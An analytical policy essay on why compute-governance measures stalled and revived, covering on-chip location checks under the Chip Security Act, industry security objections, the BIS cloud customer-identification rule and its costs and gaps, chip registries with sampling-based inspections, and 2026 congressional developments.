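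Money has not solved every problem, though. Companies have used hardened enclosures to protect security processors for decades, and IBM sells one with the highest US government security rating. Petrie and Aarne still thought governments could probably break into the best of them. Cryptographic proofs, which could verify training without trusted hardware, have benefited from years of work on blockchains, but IFP, the think tank that published Ammann and Dalrymple's essay, calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. Liu and Sharma cite one such system that needs up to a second for each training update on a model with 10 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of the largest model Liu and Sharma tested.

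Meters, FlexHEG and training-run verification were already immature in 2023 and 2024, when the Biden administration wanted more oversight of AI. If weak demand kept them immature, it was weak before the 2025 shift, so the reply also differs from the lost-demand explanation in its timing.

Researchers could have tested on a modest budget whether firmware licensing works on an H100, or whether the network device leaks secrets. Weak demand is the more likely reason that nobody had published results from such tests. But nobody knows how much it would cost to make an enclosure that a government laboratory can't open, or a training record that a determined developer can't forge. Proposals that depend on either had a design problem regardless of who was president.

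## Do built-in controls weaken security or drive buyers away?

A tracking function that no smuggler could fool could still be a bad idea if it gave hackers a way into every chip that carries it or drove foreign buyers to other suppliers. Opponents of the Chip Security Act have stressed these two risks most.

### A way in for attackers

Nvidia argued that built-in controls weaken security in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A back door is a hidden way around a system's normal protections, and a kill switch lets somebody disable a device remotely. Nvidia said its chips had neither and never should. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of defence, so that one mistake doesn't expose everything. A kill switch in the hardware would remove that protection, because anyone who stole the key or found a bug could shut down every chip of that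 design, and owners couldn't remove the switch. Nvidia pointed out that its processors are used by hospitals and air-traffic controllers as well as data centres.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that works with technology companies, applied the argument to the Chip Security Act. American agencies and allied armed forces use the same chips that Nvidia exports. An attacker who cracked the location function could locate sensitive machines, and could turn them off if the function could also disable chips. The Center also worried about old chips, because owners often keep using hardware after the manufacturer stops fixing its software. Both Nvidia and the Center cited the Clipper chip, a failed US government encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to listen in.

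### Reporting and disabling

The argument is much stronger against some functions than others.

| Function | What an attacker could gain | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the data centre | Nothing through the chip, which has no new function | No |
| Chip answers timed messages | Its rough location, and possibly a way in if the added software has a bug | Partly |
| Chip needs a licence that expires | The power to stop honest users' chips by blocking renewals | Yes |
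| Chip has a remote off switch | The power to stop chips at will | Yes, fully |

CAIS Action Fund points out that software for timed location checks would have no control over a chip's performance, so a chip moved to another country would keep working. An attacker who took over a landmark server could report a false location but couldn't shut down a data centre.

Adding any software to a chip carries some risk, and firmware bugs can be especially serious because firmware runs underneath the computer's other protections. But Nvidia's chips already accept firmware updates signed by the company, and newer ones prove their identity over a network. A location check would add to these risks without creating a new power to disable anything.

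Location data can also be sensitive. CAIS Action Fund says a check would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles. It says this reveals less than the power readings operators already collect, which can show when a company is training a model. That may reassure a commercial cloud company, but a defence ministry might not want anyone to record even which country its chips are in. CAIS Action Fund also says companies would hold the data and notify the government only of credible evidence of diversion. But the bill's registry provision would let the Commerce Department keep its own record, which foreign spies would want to obtain.

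CAIS Action Fund supports its case by quoting Nvidia's statement that software features under the user's control are not back doors, but it leaves out the word "optional" at the start of Nvidia's phrase. A check that US law requires isn't optional, and it would be useless if a smuggler could switch it off without anyone noticing. Nvidia's objection to taking control away from the owner therefore applies to a publicly known location check, though its objection to secret access doesn't.

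### How the bill changed

The kill-switch objection had some basis in the original version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads in the House with Foster. The bill started with location checks, but it would also have required the Commerce Department to study, within a year, ways to check what a chip was computing and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The department could then have required those methods on exported chips. Since nobody knows in advance which chips smugglers will take, every exported chip would have had to carry the disabling function.

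A marked-up redraft dated 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), no longer contained either item. It also added a clause stating that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a "geofencing" mechanism, which stops a chip working outside a set area. The drafters had therefore dealt with much of the objection before Nvidia published its post, although Nvidia may not have seen the redraft. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a draft from late August, kept the changes.

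CAIS Action Fund overstates this clause in claiming that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A law that doesn't direct officials to do something may still leave them free to do it. The later drafts still told the department to study "any other method" it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and let it require improved mechanisms afterwards. Opponents could therefore reasonably ask for an outright ban on kill switches.

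*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) offered a narrower version for the annual defence bill in June 2026. It would exempt chips in the United States and products that companies don't design or market for AI data centres. The second exemption should cover most of the medical and radar equipment that Nvidia listed. The amendment also wouldn't direct officials to require physical changes to chips for location checks. Nvidia might still install the same software on chips in the United States for convenience, despite their exemption. The amendment also changed a promise not to "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity into one not to "meaningfully undermine" it, which suggests the drafters accepted that any added function carries some risk.

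### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, the chip that the Trump administration had just allowed the company to sell in China again. The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also mentioned US lawmakers' call for tracking, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control.

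The bill probably wouldn't have applied to the H20, because it covered chips above BIS's 2023 performance limits and the H20 was below them. Still, the chip industry's fears seemed to have come true, since the bill had given a foreign government a reason to distrust American chips before it reached a vote.

Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20 chips suffered. Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s and had just ordered 300,000 from TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. Regulators then told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new orders on security grounds, Notebookcheck reported. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described notices to a range of firms, with the strongest warnings against using the H20 for government or national security work. Tom's Hardware, citing the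 *Financial Times*, reported that companies were delaying purchases and cutting orders.

But the tracking bill was only one possible cause. On 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to keep China using America's fourth-best AI chip. Chinese officials found his remarks "insulting" and pushed companies harder to buy Chinese chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. Tom's Hardware also reported that Beijing had told data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from domestic manufacturers. That policy would have reduced Nvidia's sales even if nobody in Congress had proposed tracking.

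We can't separate these causes by the order of events in 2025. Huizenga and Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May, but Washington blocked H20 sales from April until July, so Beijing had no orders to discourage when the bill appeared. Better evidence came in January 2026, when China let three of its largest technology companies buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The bill was still before Congress, and Nvidia had announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, a month earlier. If fear of tracking had been Beijing's main reason for rejecting the H20, it should have rejected the H200 too.

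China's complaints also changed. In July 2026, when the act looked set to be added to the Senate's defence bill, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of damage to global supply chains and accused the United States of politicising trade. His statement, as quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), didn't mention back doors.

Chinese officials may still have been sincerely worried about using American chips in government offices, much as American officials worry about Huawei equipment in U.S. networks. The summons shows that a tracking proposal can make it easier for them to justify rejecting American chips, but it is weak evidence that the proposal itself reduced Nvidia's sales.

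### Buyers outside China

This argument depends more on customers in countries such as Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, whose governments have no plan to replace American chips with their own. In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025), a trade association for 80 technology companies, warned that Chinese manufacturers could advertise their chips as "tracking-free". American allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that seemed more private. ITI wrote of "strong indications" that US companies would become less competitive, but gave no estimate of lost sales.

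Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which opposes the act, accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to check where their chips are. It objects that a government mandate would suggest growing US control over the technology. If so, software that buyers accept from Nvidia could drive them away once Congress requires it, and better engineering wouldn't make much difference.

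Critics who don't sell chips share some of these concerns. CSIS warned that a poorly calibrated act could erode trust in American technology. Shao (2026), in a law-journal note, argued that ambiguous language and weak enforcement could hurt the US chip industry without stopping diversion. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy said that security mechanisms would need extra components and power, and could make chips slower. A secure enclosure might have these effects, but a location check that occasionally signs a random number would not noticeably slow a chip.

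Buyers who dislike tracking can switch only if another supplier has suitable chips to sell. *Action Alert* (2026), by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap would grow to seventeen times by 2027. The Center for AI Safety says that Huawei could produce only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese companies wanted an estimated 1.8 million Nvidia H20s. ITI wrote that China was tripling its production capacity. If Huawei's output also tripled, to 600,000, it would still equal only a third of the number of H20s Chinese companies wanted, leaving few chips for export.

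The comparison is rough because the chips differ in power, and both advocacy groups want the bill to pass. Still, it suggests most foreign buyers couldn't have switched to Chinese chips in 2025 or 2026. The threat is more serious over a longer period. A government planning its computing for the next ten years might start buying some Chinese chips early so it doesn't depend on Washington.

### Could tracking increase sales?

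Supporters argue that tracking would help American companies sell more chips. Without it, the Center for AI Safety says, BIS must either restrict exports to countries where smuggling is common, which encourages those countries to buy Chinese chips, or allow the exports and accept that some chips will end up in China. A reliable location check could let BIS approve sales it would otherwise refuse. In a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the bill's lead sponsors said new checks would "open new markets" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

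These extra sales depend on officials relaxing the rules, which the bill doesn't oblige them to do. The drafts of July and August 2025 proposed faster licensing for chips with improved security mechanisms. The June 2026 version contained only unspecified incentives, along with a request for the Commerce Department to recommend any changes to export controls. A company would pay for the checks without knowing whether it would gain new customers. Tracking would also add fewer sales under an administration already keen to approve exports, because it refuses fewer to begin with.

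In June 2026 six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill, according to the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). They told congressional leaders that it would close gaps in export controls and make American chip companies more competitive, as ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* reported. Their experience makes them credible on whether companies can track goods, but they might win business from a law that requires tracking. Their endorsement is not evidence that foreign buyers would accept chips that can be tracked.

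The same conflict of interest affects *The Chip Security Act*, a February 2026 paper by the American Security Fund and GeoComply, which sells location checks. The paper notes that the US Treasury already requires online financial companies to know where their users are, so that they don't serve people in sanctioned countries. This shows that location checks can become a routine part of national security regulation. But a customer who dislikes a bank's checks can usually switch banks, while a government that builds its public services on Nvidia chips would find it much harder to switch suppliers.

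### What the cost estimates leave out

The official estimate covers only a small part of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, costing $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. Companies that make or sell chips without needing an export licence would also have to provide information on request. The office expects this to cost them less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats a requirement on private companies as major.

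The budget office's estimate doesn't include what exporters would spend on location checks. The office doesn't count conditions on an export licence as a mandate, because companies have no right to a licence. It also didn't estimate sales lost to foreign competitors.

Lost sales could easily be the largest cost. CAIS Action Fund's smuggling estimate implies a price of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. At those prices, losing orders for just 250 to 350 chips would cost as much as the highest estimate for a year of running the landmark servers. However, some of the lost orders would come from smugglers' front companies, whose purchases the law is meant to stop.

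Sales figures from China can't show how many honest buyers would leave because of tracking. The April 2025 ban alone had cost Nvidia billions in Chinese revenue, according to Gulf Times' *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025). If Huawei gained market share in China, the cause could be that ban, Beijing's quota for domestic chips or fear of tracking. It would be better to compare sales before and after a tracking requirement in countries that are free to choose between suppliers. No law had required tracking by the end of 2025, so this comparison wasn't yet possible.

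### A flaw, a price or a bargaining position?

The kill-switch objection was about a real flaw in the May 2025 bill, but the drafters fixed most of it within two months, without any new engineering. The objection therefore can't explain why location checks were still not legally required at the end of that year. The danger is inherent in licences and off switches, because a function that can stop a smuggler's chip can also stop an honest owner's. Petrie and Aarne's idea of requiring several parties to approve rule changes would make abuse harder but wouldn't remove the power to disable chips. The security argument supports the design-flaw explanation for mechanisms that disable chips, but barely supports it for those that only report.

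Distrust among foreign buyers is a drawback of any control that Washington imposes on exported chips, however well engineers design it. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised this problem in January 2024, so the 2025 shift didn't create it. The problem mattered more once policymakers cared more about exports, as the design-flaw explanation predicts. But neither Congress nor the Commerce Department had published a measurement of that distrust. A government that badly wanted tracking could have asked foreign buyers what they would accept, or offered faster licences to those who volunteered for a trial.

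The industry's warnings also helped it bargain over the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association still called the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven" after Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia later required foreign neoclouds to use that software, so it evidently didn't expect location checks on its own terms to drive away too many customers. It may still have believed that a government mandate would, but lawmakers had to rely on the industry's claims about how many. Insofar as this unmeasured risk delayed the bill, the delay is better evidence of weak political demand than of a flaw in location checks.

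## Why were records of cloud customers and chip owners never required?

Neither checks on cloud customers nor a chip registry was required by the end of 2025, although the proposal for customer checks began with a presidential order in January 2021. Both mainly need forms, databases and people to review the records. Neither puts a new control in the chip, so fears about back doors and kill switches don't apply. If unfinished engineering were the main reason that compute governance stalled, these two proposals should have gone furthest, so their failure to become requirements suggests that something else held them back.

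### A rule written to catch hackers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to make hackers who rent servers easier to trace. A hacker can rent a server for an attack, abandon it and rent another before investigators arrive. BIS also blamed foreign resellers in its proposed cloud rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Resellers rent American computing power to their own customers and may not record who those customers are.

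Two days after the order was issued, a law-firm alert, *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), warned that it would impose customer checks on many technology companies. An article on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, noted that the order's definition of cloud services could include other kinds of IT company and that the Biden administration might delay the rule.

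The Commerce Department received 21 comments on its first notice, issued in September 2021. Some commenters wanted the rule to be as broad as possible. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, argued for including web hosting and domain name registration. Others doubted that identity checks would work, since capable hackers would get round them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left out domain registration but otherwise kept the order's definition of the services covered, which it called "expansive".

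In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreigners who trained certain large AI models. The companies would also have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. BIS combined the requirements of this order and the earlier one in a single proposal.

Both orders told the department to "propose" regulations, so neither required BIS to issue a final rule. The Biden administration's national cybersecurity plan likewise told the department to publish a proposed rule, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. BIS fulfilled both presidents' orders when it published the proposal in January 2024.

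### What cloud companies would have had to do

Each American provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses (the network addresses from which the customer connected). It would also have had to determine which customers were foreign and verify their identities. If a customer was a company, the provider would have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controlled the company or held at least 25 percent of it.

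Providers would have had to keep these records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. Every year they would have had to certify to BIS that the programme was up to date and report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. They would also have had to make foreign resellers run similar programmes, and to drop within 30 days any reseller that didn't. The Commerce Secretary could have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country if hackers there made heavy use of American servers.

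Separately, a provider would have had to report to BIS within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was using its computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. Under BIS's definition of knowledge, a provider that deliberately ignored signs of such training would have been treated as knowing about it.

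BIS didn't say how large a model had to be, though. It planned to settle that later in "interpretive rules", which it could publish without asking for comments. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that this would be illegal, because the size threshold would determine what companies had to do.

A provider could also have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it had a good programme for detecting abuse. The exemption didn't cover the AI reports, so an exempt provider might have had to name a foreign customer whose identity it had never verified.

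### How much would the checks have cost?

BIS estimated that the rule would cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range was so wide largely because BIS didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. It identified about 25 core providers. For the upper estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although it thought most of them didn't resell cloud services.

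BIS also assumed that each company would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, with each check taking 20 minutes and costing $39. A company the size of Amazon must open far more foreign accounts. The upper estimate therefore probably includes too many companies and too few customers. In that estimate, updating the written programmes up to three times a year costs $72.8 million, slightly more than the $71.5 million for checking customers.

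The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought $39 was far too low. It cited a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. BIS's upper estimate implies about 1.8 million checks a year, which would cost more than $900 million at $500 each and more than $8 billion at $4,500. But the survey came from Fenergo, which sells customer-checking software to banks, and banks have to find out much more about corporate clients than BIS was asking of cloud companies. The coalition showed that BIS's estimate could easily be wrong, but it didn't establish a better one.

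### What the commenters objected to

The proposed definition covered any service that provides computing resources and lets a customer run software that is "not predefined". BIS said this included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers, and services that look up website addresses. The coalition replied that customers can't run their own software on either in any meaningful way. It argued that if those services counted, email, cloud storage and every blogging platform might count too.

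BIS said that providers would have to verify only foreign customers. But a provider can't be sure a customer is American without checking, so the coalition expected its members to end up verifying everyone, which it compared to making people get "a license to use the Internet". The text of the proposal supports this expectation, because it would have required "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be American. BIS itself asked commenters whether the information it wanted would be enough to tell foreign customers from others.

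Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, questioned whether the checks would stop anyone, because hackers could give false names or avoid the checks on foreigners by stealing Americans' login details. ITIF also expected the rule to be ineffective. BIS published the proposal in January 2024 even though the president's telecommunications security committee, whose members are industry executives, had concluded four months earlier that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse.

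Voci also raised privacy concerns. European regulators already worried that American agencies could read Europeans' data, and a new collection of customer records might endanger the agreement that lets companies move personal data across the Atlantic. European customers might switch to local cloud companies. BIS had made one concession to privacy and cost by dropping the order's idea of collecting national identification numbers. Voci wanted it to go further and check only customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempt those from allied countries. That would have cut the burden, but a Chinese company could have avoided the checks by renting through a subsidiary in an exempt country.

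CSET supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay requiring the AI reports until allies had matching rules. Otherwise, a foreign developer could avoid the reports by renting from a provider in another country, and the United States would lose both the business and the information.

### Large AI customers are few and easy to notice

Most of these objections are much weaker against a rule that covers only large AI training runs. Suppose a run uses 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed. The run takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

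At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the developer's bill would be about $139 million, too much to charge to a stolen credit card. The most expensive bank-style check, at $4,500, would add about 0.003 percent. A provider negotiating a contract of that size also has every reason to find out who will pay. Because the customer is a company, the check need not reveal much about private individuals.

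Hackers, by contrast, can do a lot of damage from one cheap server. A rule to catch them has to cover very small customers, which is why it would have affected so many people. BIS combined the two purposes, which exposed the AI reports to objections mainly about hacking. Voci asked the department to separate the two purposes.

BIS could have narrowed the rule by exempting everyone who rented less than a certain amount of computing power, since Executive Order 13984 let the Commerce Secretary exempt any type of account after consulting other departments. Egan and Heim had recommended a threshold of this kind for AI in 2023. But exempting small accounts would have defeated the order's original purpose and left BIS with an AI rule based mostly on an order about hackers.

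### How a customer could have stayed hidden

A narrower rule would still have had gaps. A Chinese developer could have set up a shell company in Singapore with a local director and hidden the real owner. Requiring customers to name their beneficial owners would have made this harder, but if five investors each held 20 percent, none would have reached the 25 percent threshold, and the provider would have had to find another way to tell whether one of them was in control. Even a successful check wouldn't necessarily have stopped the customer, because the rule mostly required providers to identify foreign customers, not refuse them.

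The rule did not cover American customers whose beneficial owners were all American. BIS counted anyone located in the United States as American for this purpose. A California company could have trained a model of any size on rented chips without its provider reporting anything under this rule. This exemption mattered little for export control, but it made the rule nearly useless for overseeing American developers. BIS tried to cover them separately with the training-run reporting rule it proposed in September 2024.

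The rule also didn't treat an American provider's foreign subsidiaries as American providers. A customer who signed with a subsidiary in Singapore might have escaped the checks, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller.

A developer could also divide the work among several providers. If ten providers each rented out about 2,900 chips for 100 days, each would see only 10^25 operations. With a reporting threshold of 10^26, no provider would have had to report the customer unless it learned about the other nine.

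Dividing a run this way is technically hard because the chips at different sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. If the model had a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, every site would have to send about 2 terabytes at each exchange. That takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, whereas a training step might take ten seconds. If the sites exchanged updates after every step, their chips would be idle more than 90 percent of the time.

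Newer methods exchange updates much less often. If the sites exchanged them every 38 minutes, as in the experiment Ansari described, the same transfer would add only about 7 percent to the training time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient, and the published experiments involved much smaller models. The developer would also have to get ten companies' hardware working together and protect ten copies of a valuable model from theft.

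Using the providers in turn would be easier. The developer could rent all 29,000 chips from one company for ten days, save the partly trained model and continue training it at the next. Each provider would again see 10^25 operations, and the sites would not need to communicate during training. But it would be difficult to find ten companies with that many chips free at the right time.

BIS could counter both methods by making providers report customers at a threshold well below the limit, perhaps 10^24 operations, and adding up the totals itself. But it would need to recognise when customers with different names were the same developer, because a developer could hide a divided run behind ten shell companies even if every provider followed the rule.

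### Is the cloud rule still alive?

BIS did not issue a final rule in 2024 or 2025. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted.

The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 suggests that finishing the cloud rule was no longer a priority. It named three important upcoming rules from BIS: a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, a process for adding copper products to tariffs, and looser export controls on drones. The statement covers only priorities, so the cloud rule's absence doesn't show whether the department had formally withdrawn it or just set it aside.

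Being on the list did not guarantee progress either. BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule's replacement only about two weeks after sending it to White House reviewers, according to Chemical Facility Security News.

The department still had some interest in regulating cloud computing. According to a digest by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department's 2025 agenda included a proposal for export controls on cloud services from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. Unlike the customer checks, which would have burdened Amazon, Microsoft and Google, this proposal would have regulated companies tied to countries such as China.

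### A ledger of where chips should be

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, model, owner and site. The hard part would be keeping the registry accurate after the first sale. Nvidia might sell a chip to a server maker, which sells it to a distributor in Malaysia, which sells it to a data centre. In a workable version, each seller would report the transfer and remain responsible for the chip until the buyer confirmed receipt. Owners would also report chips they had scrapped or sent for repair.

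These rules would stop a distributor from inventing a buyer. It could still sell to a second shell company that confirmed receipt and then vanished, but investigators would at least know the chips' last recorded owner.

The registry and location verification are most useful together. The registry records where each chip should be but can't reveal a false entry by itself. Officials could find false entries by checking chips' locations or by sending inspectors to data centres. They also need a list of existing chips, because a location check can't otherwise detect a chip that has never been switched on.

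By the end of 2024, Shavit, Sastry and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute had all called for some kind of registry. A year later, BIS had not published a draft of its own. The only official text was the record-keeping clause in the Chip Security Act.

Giving each chip a permanent identifier is less of a problem for newer Nvidia chips, which can prove their identity while running. Officials could have started a registry with those chips and added others later.

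### Testing the ledger with 60 inspections

Inspectors wouldn't have to see every chip to find out whether the registry was badly wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the registered chips are missing from their sites. A randomly chosen chip then has a 95 percent chance of being in place, and the chance that *n* chips are all in place is 0.95^n. The chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − 0.95^n

For 60 chips, this is 1 − 0.046, or about 95 percent. The result is almost the same for a registry of 100,000 chips as for one of 10 million, because it depends on the share of chips that are missing.

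| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Small losses are hard to detect. If 1,000 chips were missing from a registry of a million, inspectors would need almost 3,000 checks to be reasonably sure of noticing. They could manage with fewer by concentrating on new distributors and countries where smuggling is common, since the missing chips are unlikely to be spread evenly.

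A missing chip also isn't proof of smuggling, since it may have broken. At the failure rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, if nobody recorded a year's broken chips, a sample of 60 would have about a 24 percent chance of including at least one. Inspectors must also check that a chip they find is the right one and not a dummy like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme. They would need to switch the chip on and have it authenticate itself. They would also need to arrive with too little warning for the owner to borrow a replacement.

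### Did BIS have enough people?

BIS has many other duties. According to the Department of Commerce, it administers five sets of regulations, including those on chemical weapons declarations and inspections, and investigates whether imports threaten national security. It has nine enforcement offices in the United States and export control officers at several embassies and consulates. The few officers abroad would have to do many of the registry inspections.

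If one officer could check two chips a day for 250 days a year, the 60 checks in the example would take six weeks, and the 2,995 checks needed to detect a loss of 0.1 percent would take six years. BIS could therefore have run a rough test of a registry with its existing staff, but not a precise one. Investigating each missing chip would have taken more time.

BIS would have needed few people to handle the paperwork for the cloud rule. It expected 500 notifications a year, each requiring ten hours from each of two employees, at $102.30 an hour. BIS put the total at $409,200, but these numbers multiply to $1,023,000. The work would have taken 10,000 hours a year, or about five full-time employees, and the corrected cost is about 0.2 percent of the $450 million the administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. The estimate left out the cost of investigating suspicious customers, which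 could have been much larger.

BIS had too few people to do everything, but staff shortages don't easily explain why it didn't finish writing the cloud rule, because officials chose what to leave undone. The same office completed its ban on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars while the cloud rule was waiting. The administration later made copper tariffs and drones priorities for the bureau.

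### Weak demand from the start

The delay began under President Biden, so the 2025 shift can't have caused it. The shift also left the legal basis for the identity checks in place, but officials in the new administration evidently gave priority to other work.

The design-flaw explanation fits the part of the rule aimed at hackers, since a cautious official had reason to hesitate over it in 2024. Better drafting could have excluded blogging platforms, but it couldn't have stopped hackers from using stolen American identities. BIS also had no good evidence that the benefits would justify checking so many people.

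For AI training, the flaws were mostly in how BIS wrote the rule. BIS could have separated the AI reports from the identity checks, named a threshold and covered only the largest customers. None of this needed inventing, and Egan and Heim had described most of it before BIS published its proposal. Such a rule would have missed some shell companies and split training runs, but it would have cost little and given Washington a partial list of foreigners training large models. The simplest explanation for why BIS didn't write it this way is that there was enough political demand to produce a proposal but not to get it fixed. The 2025 shift then made a fix less likely.

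The registry had even less official support to lose. The first official text appeared only after the policy shift, in response to smuggling, so the shift didn't stop an existing official plan.

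## What came back when political demand returned in 2026?

By the first week of December 2026, the Chip Security Act was about to enter the annual defence bill, and a new BIS rule limited how much computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad. Both were meant to keep American computing power from China. Renewed political demand did not revive on-chip limits on use, verification of training runs, or a duty on American cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers.

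The events of 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment on the two explanations, because demand for controls on China rose quickly for reasons that had little to do with how well the tools worked. The experiment is imperfect because demand in Congress had never disappeared, Nvidia had announced its location software in December 2025, and the drafters had already changed the bill substantially since introducing it.

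### From an indictment to the defence bill

The Chip Security Act had gone ten months without a committee vote when US prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder and others in a smuggling case in March 2026. A week later, on 26 March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the effort new urgency. The bill already had sponsors from both parties, but the case made smuggling much harder to dismiss.

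In July, senators planned to add the act to their version of the defence bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had not yet taken a public position on any of the three bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks' website.

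Democrats then voted against opening debate on the Senate bill over the Iran war and the bill's cost, not over chips. The House passed its own version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed one. Whether the chip measures became law therefore depended on negotiations between leaders of the two chambers.

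In September, the chip companies Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the White House to remove or soften the measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

After reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of an Nvidia partner, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later; Beijing denies the spying allegation.

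The political effect was immediate. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a "developing consensus" in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers were by then pressing for a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. More of them were criticising Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the administration's refusal to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies, and senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out.

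*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts in the defense bill, and that Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed. Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. He then signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

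As of 4 December, the leaders had not published the final text, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected Trump to sign because he wanted the bill's military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. The Chip Security Act had not become law, but it was much closer than it had been a year earlier.

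On 3 December 2025, exactly a year before Scott's endorsement, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first call on advanced chips. Congress has since come close to adopting the stricter AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of the best chips to China outright. Neither measure needs new technology, so the shift did not depend on a technical advance. Because the Chip Security Act advanced in the same package, its progress probably also owed more to politics than to better technology.

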